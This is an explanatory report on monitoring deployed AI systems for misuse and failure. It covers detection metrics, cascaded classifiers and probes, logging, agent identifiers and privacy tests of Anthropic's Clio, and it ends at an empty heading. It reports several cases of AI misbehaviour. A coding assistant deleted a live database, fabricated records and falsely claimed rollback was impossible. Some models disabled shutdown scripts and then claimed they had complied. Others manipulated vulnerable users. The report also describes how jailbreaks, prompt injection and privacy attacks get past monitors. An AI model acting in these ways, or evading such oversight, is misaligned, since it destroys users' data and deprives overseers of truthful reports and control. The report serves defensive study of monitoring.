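# Monitoring Deployed AI Systems Across Many Users and Sites to Detect Misuse and Failure

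## What wide-area monitoring is and who can see what

In late September 2024, Anthropic found a network of automated accounts using similar prompts to write spam for search engines, according to *Clio* (2024), the AI company's post about its tool for analysing conversations in bulk. No single conversation broke Anthropic's usage policy, but the pattern across the accounts did, and the company removed the network.

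Wide-area monitoring means collecting and combining signals from many deployments of AI systems to find misuse or faults that one deployment alone may not reveal. A deployment is a model in use in a particular setting, such as a chatbot or a hospital's note-taking software. The provider is the organisation that offers the model to others through an application or a programming interface, and the deployer is the organisation that uses the model in its own product or operations. Monitoring may cover only one provider's accounts, or it may draw on several companies, their customers and outsiders who have noticed something wrong.

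The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review commissioned by governments, says that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. It also says that a small number of models underpins applications in healthcare, finance and education.

The wider field is usually called post-deployment monitoring. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses that term for any measurement made once a system is at least partly in operation. A single organisation can do much of this alone, such as checking that its service stays up. Wide-area monitoring is the part that requires observations from more than one place.

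Wide-area monitoring differs from pre-release testing, in which testers choose the inputs and examine the model in a controlled setting. Such tests are necessary, but they are poor predictors of how a model behaves in real use. Bengio and colleagues cite a medical study in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers in a set of more than 300,000 real interactions. They add that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so testing could miss a dangerous capability. No test of the model would have found the spam network, because the evidence was in the accounts rather than the model.

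Filters that judge one request at a time do work on live traffic, and Bengio and colleagues rate filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse. However, a person can spread a harmful task over several requests that each look innocent, and harm can also build up slowly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, after months of separate ChatGPT conversations in which the model gave harmful advice and mentioned suicide 1,275 times. Checking each message separately does not detect this kind of buildup.

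### Misuse and failure

Misuse is a person using the system to cause harm, while failure is the system doing something nobody wanted. Both need monitoring, but they leave different traces, so a monitor built to detect one can miss nearly all cases of the other.

People who misuse a system usually have a reason to hide, and they adapt when a method stops working. The system may be working perfectly while they misuse it. A fraudster needs fluent, competent answers, so error rates and satisfaction scores look healthy. Evidence of misuse therefore has to come from what people ask for, in what order, and how closely one account's behaviour resembles another's.

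With a failure, nobody is hiding anything, and the user is often the person harmed and may well complain. But a wrong answer can look exactly like a right one in the provider's logs. Rao and colleagues report that the verified answers a monitor would need to check live outputs often arrive late, are expensive or do not exist. The signals therefore come largely from outcomes: corrections, complaints, an error rate that rises above its baseline, or the same odd behaviour in organisations that share only the model. That last signal matters because, as Bengio and colleagues explain, a fault in a widely used model can spread to every application that depends on it. A deployer who sees one strange result may reasonably attribute it to chance.

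Counts of failures also mislead unless someone knows how much the system was used. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out that a more harmful system looks the same as a more widely deployed one, and proposes estimating exposure and harm separately. If one system draws 50 complaints in a million uses and another draws 10 in ten thousand, the second has fewer complaints but twenty times the rate.

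Some cases involve both misuse and failure. An outsider may hide instructions in a web page so that someone else's AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, follows them. The outsider is misusing the agent, but its owner sees only a malfunction. The person behind a worrying conversation may also be at risk rather than malicious. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives user monitoring two purposes, finding malicious users and finding vulnerable users whom a system may harm psychologically.

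### The chain of vantage points

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) finds that regulations and standards mostly place the duty to monitor on the organisations that develop, provide or deploy a system, which work from whatever operational data they hold. It adds that effective monitoring also needs users, auditors, researchers and incident databases. Each of them offers a vantage point from which some part of AI use is visible. The table follows the chain from the provider outwards and shows what is typically visible from each point, though contracts or privacy law may narrow the view further.

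| Vantage point | What it sees | What it cannot see | Can it intervene? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Requests, answers and account details on its own service | What people do with the answers; often a deployer's end users; rival services | Yes: block requests, close accounts, change the model |
| Cloud host | Who rents computing power, how much and when | Usually the content and purpose of the work | Yes, but bluntly: suspend a customer |
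| Deployer | Its own users, its product's logs, results in its own operations | Other deployers' experience; the inside of the model | Yes, within its product: block a user, switch off a feature |
| End user | One exchange and what came of it | Whether anyone else had the same trouble | Barely: stop using the system, complain |
| Sites and people an agent touches | The agent's visits, messages and orders | Often who sent it, on what instructions, or that it is an agent at all | Locally: refuse or block it |
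| The public, including journalists, researchers and incident databases | Harm that someone noticed and reported | Unreported harm; the total amount of use | Not directly: warn and press others to act |

Providers have the broadest view and the strongest means of acting, which explains why so much of the published practice comes from them. But much of what happens is hidden from them. Rao and colleagues quote the 2024 *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a survey of what developers disclose, on this point: developers do not know how their model is being used unless a deployer monitors that use, or hears about it from its own customers, and passes the information on. Often the deployer cannot pass it on, because activity logs may contain personal data that the law forbids it to share without consent. A provider may also have promised business customers not to look at their activity.

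Deployers also miss some AI use. Participants in the workshops behind the report by Rao and colleagues described employees who have approved AI tools at work but still ask some questions through a personal account, so the employer does not know who uses which system. A cloud host's position varies more than the table shows, because a cloud company that also serves models to customers is in a position much closer to a provider's.

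The sites that agents visit could provide excellent evidence, because they observe what a system does as well as what it writes, but at present they can seldom tell whose agent has arrived. Bengio and colleagues mention that developers are working on protocols for agents to identify themselves, though Rao and colleagues judge such identifiers neither standardised nor mature. News coverage largely determines which incidents the public learns about. As a remedy, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends a system that pools incident reports from developers and users, like those used in aviation and other fields. Providers cannot see how people use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

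Ziosi and colleagues sort the information used in monitoring into three categories, which come from different parts of this chain. Data on where models are in use, by sector and country, come mostly from voluntary disclosures and surveys. Deployers hold data on how people use particular applications, but record them inconsistently. Data on incidents and wider effects accumulate in public databases whose formats do not match. The review's authors consider connecting these data an open problem. An investigator tracing a harm from a model, through a product, to the person it hurt will typically need records from organisations that have no agreement to share them.

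### The basic measures of detection

A few measures describe how well any of these monitors works. The table illustrates them with an invented provider whose service handles 10 million conversations a week.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all observed activity that is truly harmful or faulty | 1,000 of the 10 million conversations are harmful: 0.01% |
| Recall | Share of true cases within the monitored activity that the system flags | It flags 800 of the 1,000: 80% |
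| False-positive rate | Share of harmless activity that the system wrongly flags | It flags 99,990 of 9,999,000 harmless conversations: 1% |
| Precision | Share of flagged cases that are true cases | 800 of 100,790 flags are right: about 0.8% |
| Coverage | Share of all relevant AI use, or of all harmful use, that any monitor can observe | Another 1,000 harmful conversations take place where nobody is watching: 50% of harmful use |
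| Detection delay | Time from the start of misuse or a fault to the moment someone able to act knows of it | A fraud starts on 1 March and an investigator learns of it on 22 March: 21 days |
| Response capacity | Number of cases that investigators and other responders can handle in a given time | Ten investigators each close 20 cases a day: 1,000 in a five-day week |

The surprising figure is the precision. A detector that catches four-fifths of the harm and errs on only one harmless conversation in a hundred sounds respectable, and yet more than 99 of every 100 flags are wrong. The reason is the base rate, as the formula makes plain:

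precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

If 10% of all conversations were harmful, about 90% of the same detector's flags would be correct. When only 0.01% are harmful, false flags far outnumber correct ones, even though the detector flags only 1% of harmless conversations. The hypothetical provider would receive 100,790 flags a week and have enough staff to review 1,000.

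False positives are often ordinary conversations. Anthropic reports that its classifiers, which automatically flag harmful content, sometimes flagged job seekers who wanted advice on their own résumés, because the résumés contained personal information. They also sometimes flagged Dungeons & Dragons players who asked about combat statistics. Anthropic also reports that the classifiers sometimes missed violating content in translation requests.

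Recall is easy to confuse with coverage, which can make a provider's monitoring look better than it is. In the example, the provider may truthfully report a recall of 80%, but it can observe only half of the harmful use, so only 40% of all harmful use is detected. Recall is also the hardest of these numbers to obtain, because it requires knowing about the cases the system did not flag.

All of these measures depend on the unit being counted, so a detection rate means little unless whoever reports it states the unit. The spam network contained no true cases when counted by conversation, because every conversation complied with the policy, but it contained a clear case when counted by account or by network.

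### From observation to response

Monitoring runs as a loop of five steps: observe, flag, investigate, respond and learn. Monitors watch activity for indicators, which are facts that suggest misuse or a fault but don't prove it. When the indicators are strong enough, the system flags the case as an alert. Investigators check the alert and record an incident if the evidence meets a stated standard. Someone then responds, and lessons from the case are used to revise the indicators, the product or the rules.

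Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the web page of the company team that investigates misuse of Claude, gives a provider's version of this loop: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. These steps suit misuse, where there is somebody to identify and an account to ban. When the problem is a fault in the model, the provider may instead correct it, return to an earlier version or warn the deployers who rely on it. Bengio and colleagues caution that repairs to a system already in use disrupt the operations built on it.

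According to Ziosi and colleagues, monitoring mainly serves detection and escalation, and it reduces risk only if its signals reliably trigger a suitable and timely intervention. The link between detection and intervention is currently weak. One participant in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe found it unclear what the plan is once a monitor detects an anomaly. Ziosi and colleagues cite evidence that only a small fraction of reported AI incidents leads to any visible response.

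Monitoring methods are still new. Drawing on three workshops and 87 papers, Rao and colleagues call best practices, validated methods and even common terminology "nascent". Bengio and colleagues find that companies differ widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards and monitoring, which leaves outsiders with little evidence of how well these work across real uses. The Singapore Consensus, published in August 2026, still reports large gaps in implementation and warns that adversaries can circumvent most methods for monitoring the wider ecosystem. Even a monitor that works well today needs upkeep, because users and models change in response to each other. Ziosi and colleagues expect signals to degrade as this happens, and outdated signals lead investigators to the wrong cases.

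## Choosing what to look for, what to record and who may read it

Indicators go out of date, so anyone who runs a monitor needs a repeatable method for choosing them. A workable method is to name the harmful outcome, list the steps that lead to it, identify the traces each step leaves, and decide in advance how much evidence is needed to treat an alert as an incident.

### From a feared harm to indicators

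Suppose a company gives an AI agent access to its customer database to merge duplicate entries and correct addresses. The company fears that the agent will delete records without permission. That fear is too vague to monitor, because customers sometimes ask the company to erase their data, and staff clear out old accounts every year. The company can instead look for cases where the agent deletes customer records without approval from anyone with authority over them.

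The table lists the steps that lead there. A tool call is a request from the model for another program to do something, such as run a database command.

| Step towards the harm | What it leaves behind | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gains permission to delete | A change in the access-control system | An administrator widened its role for a planned clean-up |
| It meets an obstacle, such as two entries it cannot merge | Error messages and repeated attempts | The data are messy, and most obstacles lead to nothing |
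| It issues a delete command | A tool call with no matching approval | A manager approved the deletion by telephone |
| The records disappear | Differences from the previous night's backup | Another program removed them |
| It reports on its work | A report that omits the deletion | The report was merely short |

The delete command without a matching approval is the best single indicator because it appears at the moment of the harm and should be rare in normal work. Permission changes come earlier but are very common, while missing records are strong evidence but appear only after the damage. The company would probably raise an alert on the unapproved command alone and use the other traces to investigate.

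It might then record an incident only if the database's own log ties the deletion to the agent and the person responsible for the data confirms that nobody had approved it. If the database refused the command, the case is a near miss, which is worth recording because it reveals the same fault without the loss. Only the deployer can check for approval, because the approval is recorded in its systems.

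*AI Loss of Control Risk*, a report from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, describes a similar case from 2025 (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026). An AI coding assistant deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records that could pass validation checks, and wrongly stated that a rollback was impossible. A monitor that only counted records, or only checked their format, could have missed the deletion, but a comparison with a backup would have found it.

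The think tank's report borrows the "indications and warning" method from military intelligence, in which an "indicator" is a behaviour to watch for and an "indication" is documented evidence of it. The report proposes seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised resource acquisition, goal misgeneralisation (competent pursuit of the wrong goal), and drift in a model's behaviour. Most of these, such as scheming, are conclusions about a system and can't be searched for in a log, so a monitoring team would still have to break them down into observable facts. For unauthorised resource acquisition, the report does name traces that software can detect, including unusual permission requests and unexpected network connections.

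### Message, conversation, account, organisation or population

The unit of analysis determines which of these traces a monitor can connect. A filter can check a single message quickly and block it before any harm occurs, but a request to delete 200 records looks the same whether or not someone approved it. The whole conversation, or an agent's whole run of work, may contain an earlier instruction to change nothing. It also shows requests that escalate gradually.

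An account's activity shows what a person or program does repeatedly. Anthropic used its Clio tool to find several accounts whose traffic suggested they were reselling access to Claude, which its policies forbid. OpenAI likewise says it looks for patterns in the behaviour of hostile actors rather than isolated interactions, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*. The company said it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024.

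A fault that appears across an organisation may have an administrative cause. If every agent in one company can delete records and agents elsewhere cannot, the company's settings are a more likely cause than the model. If deletions rise in many unrelated companies after an update, the model becomes a more likely cause.

Looking across the whole population can also reveal harms that nobody has thought of. In October 2024, Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer. It ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which the model did so, without a fixed list of abuses to look for, and used the findings to refine its safety measures and act against some accounts. But the company warns that Clio finds patterns across many conversations and is no use for detecting a single case of extreme misuse.

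Population averages can also conceal harm to a small group of users. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite experiments in which models learned to manipulate vulnerable users, even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, while behaving properly with everyone else. A monitor that tracked the average quality of answers would have found little wrong. Detecting the fault would require separate results for different groups of users, and therefore more personal information about them. Monitoring larger units generally requires longer records and more links between them, so the choice of unit affects users' privacy.

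### A warning scale for loss of control

Individual indicators do not establish how serious the overall situation is. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues offer a scale for loss of control, with five warning levels above a baseline. They define loss of control as a hypothetical state in which an AI system has gone so far beyond its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the results.

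| Level | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications in research, testing or production |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in production, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3, high | Consistent patterns across different deployments; two or more indicators together; growing frequency or sophistication |
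| 4, severe | Widespread incidents; three or more indicators in a single case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
| 5, emergency | Fundamentally compromised controls, ineffective corrections and harm at scale |

Co-author Ritika Verma calls the framework's levels "distinct and explicit" in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* about it. The framework is meant to help policymakers recognise when to pause and intervene before the risk grows. That requires different people to assign the same level to the same facts, and the authors' own example suggests that they might not.

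The authors describe the database deletion as isolated and quickly contained, which fits level 2. But they also find three indicators in it: deception, self-preserving behaviour and scheming. Two indicators together are a condition of level 3, and three in a single case are a condition of level 4. The assistant also concealed what it had done and caused measurable harm. The published table separates the level 4 conditions with semicolons and "and/or", so it is unclear whether a case must meet all of them or only one. If one is enough, the deletion of a single database counts as severe, but if all are required, the case falls short of level 4 because the incidents were not widespread.

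Part of the trouble is that the scale combines two kinds of rating. It draws on the United Kingdom's terrorism threat levels, which describe the situation of a whole country, and on a US schema that grades individual cyber incidents. A rater needs to know whether to rate a country's situation or a single incident. The table also sets no numbers for "isolated" or "widespread". Level 1 depends on nobody having detected an indicator in production, so a country with poor monitoring would appear safer than one with good monitoring. The paper deliberately leaves out the current level, so others have no worked rating to copy.

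*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) grades events by severity and persistence instead. Its mildest degree, "deviation", covers harm below the economic threshold that US agencies use for national-level events, and would almost certainly include the deleted database. "Bounded" loss of control covers great damage that is difficult but not impossible to contain. Raters would probably agree more often using this scale, but it gives less warning, because a frightening behaviour that has done little damage still gets the lowest grade.

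The think tank's levels could become consistent enough to use if the people who maintain them rated only the overall situation, covered a fixed period, and required a minimum number of independent deployments for each level. Two teams could then rate the same evidence separately and publish how often they agreed. For now, the levels are better suited to starting a discussion than to triggering an automatic response.

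### What a log should hold

All of this depends on records kept before the incident. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats logging the full chain of execution as a foundational control and notes that AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, requires it. The log should let investigators reconstruct the sequence of events that led to a failure. A useful log for the customer database would hold the following.

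| Log entry | What it settles |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Whether the fault began with an update |
| Instructions and relevant context | Whether someone told the agent to delete anything |
| Tool calls, with their details | Which records the agent tried to delete |
| Permissions and approvals in force | Whether it was allowed to |
| Results and intermediate outputs | Whether the database carried out the command or refused it |
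| Handoffs between agents | Which agent passed the task on |
| Times, from synchronised clocks | What happened first |
| An identifier for the agent and the party responsible for it | Whom to contact and who must answer for the action |

*Recording Agent and Model Activity, Tool Invocation, and Prompt Chains*, part of a guide from the US research organisation RAND, links such records to detecting near misses as well as misuse.

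The agent's own explanation belongs in the log but cannot replace the other entries. In experiments by Palisade Research that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite, some models disabled a script that would have shut them down. Some later claimed to have complied, even while describing what they had done to prevent the shutdown. The database or the tool should therefore write its own record of each command, in a place the agent has no permission to edit.

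A complete log can duplicate the data that the company wanted to protect. Someone investigating a deletion needs the reference numbers of the missing records but seldom the customers' names and addresses, so the log can usually leave those out.

### Identifiers for agents

The last entry in the table is the hardest to provide. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) defines a true identifier as an attribute that every agent in a given domain has, with a different value for each agent. If agents can share a value, the attribute is a partial identifier, which narrows the search to a group. A model's name is an example, since thousands of agents may run on the same model.

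*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends identifiers that distinguish individual running copies of an agent. Otherwise, a company with 300 identical agents could know that one of them deleted records but not which one. An identifier must also be traceable to a person or organisation. The framework advises companies to assign accountability in advance, for example to the system's owner, so that it does not depend on finding a single culprit later.

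Use of such identifiers is uneven. Leading vendors of identity software already register every agent and bind it to a verified person or organisation, according to *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), which describes "no anonymous agents" as a baseline requirement in that industry. This covers organisations that buy the software. For agents in general, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged in a November update that it was too soon to know whether identity schemes would work at scale. Five months later, *AI Identity* (2026) still found no technical standard covering the full lifecycle of delegation to an agent, and no federal legislation on AI identity in the United States. There seems to be no reliable public count of agents with unique identifiers, and a monitor should not assume that any given agent has one.

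Identifiers can be designed so that only some parties learn who is behind an agent. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* describes a national system in China that hides the identity from all the businesses involved and discloses it only to an authority acting under legal process. This protects users from companies but not from an authority that abuses its position.

### Retention, access and aggregation

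The operator chooses several settings that determine who can learn what from a log, and tightening any of them makes harm harder to detect. The simplest is the retention period. If a fraud begins on 1 March, investigators learn of it on 22 March and the provider deletes conversations after 14 days, all conversations from before 8 March are gone. A longer period keeps the evidence but also exposes far more innocent conversations to thieves, curious staff and court orders. A sensible compromise is to delete raw text early, keep times, model versions and tool names for longer, and preserve the full record only where an alert is open.

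Some customers go further and sign zero-retention contracts, under which the provider does not store their requests and answers. Anthropic excludes trusted organisations with such agreements from Clio, so Clio cannot detect misuse or failures in their traffic.

Access to the data is a separate setting, and it can vary widely within one tool, as it does in Anthropic's Clio. Clio summarises each conversation, groups similar summaries and describes each group. In research use, it discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any group description that contains private information. Employees cannot access raw conversations in these runs, according to Anthropic's help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* Anthropic also built Clio without any way to analyse conversations by geography, which makes some kinds of surveillance harder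 but would also hide a regional pattern of abuse.

In the version that looks for misuse, Anthropic drops both the minimum group sizes and the removal step, because investigators want to find small groups of offenders. Results can lead back to individual accounts. The company instead protects users by restricting access. A few authorised staff see the results, and designated reviewers read flagged conversations in a secure environment.

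### Tests of Clio's privacy protections

Anthropic tested the research version by having a model rate text from 1, which identifies an individual, to 5, which identifies nobody. It counted ratings of 1 and 2 as private and accepted a rating of 3, which meant the text might narrow identification to a few thousand people. About 10% of raw conversations contained private information by this measure. The share fell to about 1.5% after the summary step. Almost all the final group descriptions rated 5 and the rest rated 4. The paper's text gives the sample size as 5,000 conversations, but its list of runs gives 25,000.

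The rating model was right on 98% of 1,237 test examples, a good result on a deliberately hard set. But its 2% error rate is larger than the 1.5% it measured after summarisation, so the 1.5% figure is rough. The paper offers no formal guarantee such as differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect a published result, because such guarantees are difficult to apply to free text. It also acknowledges that the layers might fail together.

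Those tests looked for accidental leaks, whereas Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, tested what a determined outsider could extract. They built a local copy of Clio and added invented medical conversations to 1,000 real ones from a public dataset. Their simulated attacker knew a patient's age, gender and one symptom, and could add conversations to the data and read the final summaries. The attacker correctly named the patient's illness in 39% of 100 cases when the system used Claude models. A model that guessed from the same known facts, without seeing the summaries, was right in 22%. The attacker's success rate reached 81% with one other family of models.

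Using more conversations makes the attack less successful but doesn't prevent it. With 100,000 conversations and Claude models, the attacker learned the illness in only 2% of cases even when it knew five symptoms, but every answer it gave was correct. These experiments left out Clio's final check for private information, which the researchers tested separately and found unreliable.

The researchers also examined the individual summaries before any attack and found that 49% of those written by a Claude model still contained the illness. This is compatible with Anthropic's 1.5%, because every conversation in the outside test was about someone's health, and an illness with no name attached may count as identifying nobody on Anthropic's scale. Many patients would still consider it private.

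Annamalai and colleagues reported the weakness to Anthropic. The company questioned how feasible the attack was but acknowledged the general risk, and described measures it was exploring, including better filtering and tighter access. In August 2026 it presented a pilot that opened Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, to outside researchers, and reported that third-party auditors had been unable to reidentify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider an attacker who can both plant conversations and read the published results, which wider access makes more plausible. This criticism is fair, but they tested the attack on a copy of the system, and nobody has shown it working on the live one.

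Neither set of tests covers the version that Anthropic uses to find misuse. Its results are supposed to identify accounts, so the low rates of private information in the tests don't show how well it protects users' privacy. That depends on who has access to the results, what they may do with them and whether anyone outside the company checks.

### The case against mass inspection

The civil-liberties objection would remain even if no system ever leaked. A search ordinarily requires some reason to suspect the person searched, but mass inspection covers everyone, and nearly all of those people have done nothing wrong. They ask chatbots about illnesses, marriages, debts and political views, often because they would rather not ask a person. Those who believe that a company may be reading will ask less, even if nobody is. A system that groups conversations about fraud can also easily be instructed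 to group conversations about a protest instead, and a government may demand the results. Anthropic acknowledges the risk to civil liberties and says that the outside experts it consulted raised the issue of government access to data.

Providers have several replies. Software does almost all of the inspection, and staff see only a small fraction of conversations. Monitoring is not eavesdropping, because the provider's computers have to process every request to answer it and its terms tell users about monitoring. The targets of fraud and harassment also have rights, and a company that supplies the tool can reasonably be expected to look for abuse. Methods such as Clio can also replace much of the human reading with summaries.

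These replies work well against the worry that employees browse through private chats, but less well where inspection has consequences. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI flags conversations for human review when its systems detect that a user is planning to harm others, and its reviewers can report an imminent threat to the police. A mistaken report may send police to someone's home, even if a human read very little of the conversation. Agreeing to the terms is also weak consent when an employer has chosen the tool. And limits on how the results are used rest mostly on company policy, which the company can change.

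Wrongful bans are the most common way such mistakes would affect ordinary users. The invented provider's flags are right about 0.8% of the time, and its staff review 1,000 a week. If they pick flags at random, about 8 are real cases and 992 are harmless. If reviewers wrongly confirmed 1% of the harmless ones, they would ban about 10 innocent users a week, more than the 8 or so offenders they could catch.

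Grouping accounts can also cast suspicion on innocent people, because they may behave alike. A class of students who paste in the same assignment may resemble a network of automated accounts. Anthropic acknowledges that a suspicious group may include users who have broken no rules, and says it takes no automatic action based only on Clio's groups.

A fair appeal would need to tell the user what the accusation is and put the evidence before someone who did not make the first decision. Providers have a reason to resist full explanations, since these would help offenders adapt. If retention periods are short, the conversation that would clear the user may no longer exist, but a provider can prevent this by preserving the relevant records until the time for an appeal has passed. It should also count the bans it reverses, which are among its few direct measures of false positives. The count will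 be too low, because many people who lose an account unfairly will open one with a competitor instead of appealing.

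## Screening large volumes of traffic for misuse

A provider can prevent some wrongful bans by checking a conversation several times, more carefully each time, before anyone acts on it. Checking in stages also costs less than examining every conversation closely. A provider larger than the earlier one, with 10 million conversations a day, would need 500,000 investigators to read everything if each closed 20 cases a day. A language model could read everything instead, but Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) warn in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that this could double the cost of a service if the monitoring model is as capable as the one it monitors.

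Providers screen in stages, an arrangement called a cascade. A check that uses very little compute scores every conversation, a model that uses more compute examines the ones the check flags, and people read what remains. The first check can raise many false alarms, because a flag only sends the conversation to the next stage. It must miss very little, because the later stages never receive the conversations it doesn't flag. Harm spread over several conversations can escape every stage, and finding it requires linking conversations and accounts.

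### The arithmetic of two stages

Suppose 100 of the 10 million daily conversations are harmful, a base rate of 0.001%. Stage one has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Stage two keeps 90% of the harmful conversations it receives and 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Share that is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by stage one | 95 | 99,999 | 0.095% |
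| Still flagged after stage two | about 86 | about 1,000 | about 8% |

Two automated checks have reduced 10 million conversations to about 1,085 alerts, and roughly one alert in 13 is real. The formula for precision now has a recall (R) and a false-positive rate (F) for each stage, with b as the base rate:

precision = (R₁ × R₂ × b) ÷ (R₁ × R₂ × b + F₁ × F₂ × (1 − b))

Before any check, the odds that a conversation is harmful are about 1 to 100,000. Stage one multiplies the odds by 95 (its recall divided by its false-positive rate) and stage two multiplies them by 90, bringing them to about 1 to 12. If human reviewers then confirmed 90% of the real cases and 1% of the harmless ones, the confirmed cases would involve about 77 offenders and 10 innocent users.

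Each stage also misses some real cases, so the two automated stages together have a recall of 85.5%, lower than either alone. But false positives are the larger problem. Perfect recall in stage one would add only about five real cases to the alerts, whereas halving either stage's false-positive rate would raise precision from 8% to about 15%.

If the base rate falls tenfold, to 10 harmful conversations a day, the system still produces about 1,009 alerts, but only about 9 are real and precision drops below 1%. Reviewers would do almost as much work to find a tenth as many harmful conversations. This can happen when a provider drives offenders away, even though its detectors are as good as before. Computer security has long had the same problem, and *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) credits Axelsson with formalising it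 as the "base-rate fallacy".

Correlated errors can lower precision just as much. The harmless conversations that reach stage two are those that stage one misclassified, such as a nurse's question about lethal doses, and stage two may misclassify them for the same reason. If it wrongly kept 10% of them instead of 1%, about 10,000 harmless conversations would remain and precision would again fall below 1%. If both stages made mistakes on the same harmless conversations, stage two would remove none of them. A provider therefore needs to measure stage two's false positive rate on the conversations that stage one flags, since the rate measured on ordinary traffic will probably be too low.

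### Classifiers and probes

The first stage usually uses one of two tools. One is a classifier, here a small language model trained to score text for harm. Anthropic's original system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for requests and another for answers. The company trained both on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written set of rules about permitted and forbidden content. The answer classifier scored each answer as the model wrote it, so the system could stop an answer partway.

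The first check can also be simpler. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI starts with a fast classifier that only decides whether a text is about a high-risk topic such as biology, and that a model that needs more compute then examines the texts on those topics.

The other tool is a probe, which uses the internal activity of the model that is answering the user. For every token (a word or part of a word), a language model computes long lists of numbers called activations. The simplest probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. This adds almost no computation, because the model has to compute the activations anyway. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a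 separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, about 20,000 times as many. But a probe requires access to the activations, so deployers who reach the model through a programming interface cannot use one.

It is hard to train a probe to detect harm partway through an answer, because each label applies to a whole exchange and harmful exchanges often begin with harmless text. The Anthropic team therefore gave the most weight in training to the tokens with the highest harm scores. It also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not trigger a flag.

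A detector's accuracy also depends on its training examples. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) studies probes that detect instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. Probes trained on standard data flagged most of the harmless texts that resembled attacks. In one comparison, adding harmless counterparts of the attacks to the training data cut the false alarm rate on such texts from 57% to 22%. The improved system stopped a median of 95% of successful attacks, against 79% for the standard probe, with about the same number of second-stage checks. These results are from a simulation in which 1% of the texts carried an attack, 1,000 times the base rate in the example above, and the second-stage check never missed an attack.

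### Anthropic's cascade

Anthropic's newer system guards against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Cunningham and colleagues compare four designs. They count a method as a "high-risk vulnerability" if a tester can use it to get detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

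| Design | Relative computing cost | Share of production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities per million test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

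The second design halved the rate of vulnerabilities because it read each answer together with the conversation that led to it. An answer that looks harmless on its own can look harmful when read with the question. However, this design cost 50% more than the first.

Adding a small classifier in front of the larger model reduced computation by less than one might expect, because the small classifier ran on all traffic while the larger model examined about 10% of it. Each check by the small classifier took about a third as much computation as one by the larger model, so the small classifier accounted for 77% of the total. The final design replaces the small classifier with a probe, which runs on every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%.

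Combining scores works best when the two detectors make different mistakes. On a stored set of testers' attacks, the probe's scores agreed less closely with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other. This is encouraging for detecting attacks, but the alert queue depends more on whether the detectors wrongly flag the same harmless requests. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did.

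The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a trial on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The original system had refused 0.38%, although the two intermediate designs in the table refused slightly less than the final one. The 0.05% includes correct refusals, so it is an upper limit on the share of queries wrongly refused, not a false-positive rate. At the same rates, a service with 10 million conversations a day would run 550,000 second-stage checks and make 5,000 refusals daily. If only 100 of the 10 million conversations were harmful, at least 98% of the refusals would be mistakes.

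Anthropic does not report what share of misuse the system catches in live traffic (its recall). Its main evidence comes from tests in which people paid to defeat the system made about 198,000 attempts over some 1,700 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability but no method that got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. This is good evidence that the system is hard to defeat, but the tests don't measure how much ordinary misuse it catches, and Anthropic ran them on its own product.

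### Google's probes for Gemini

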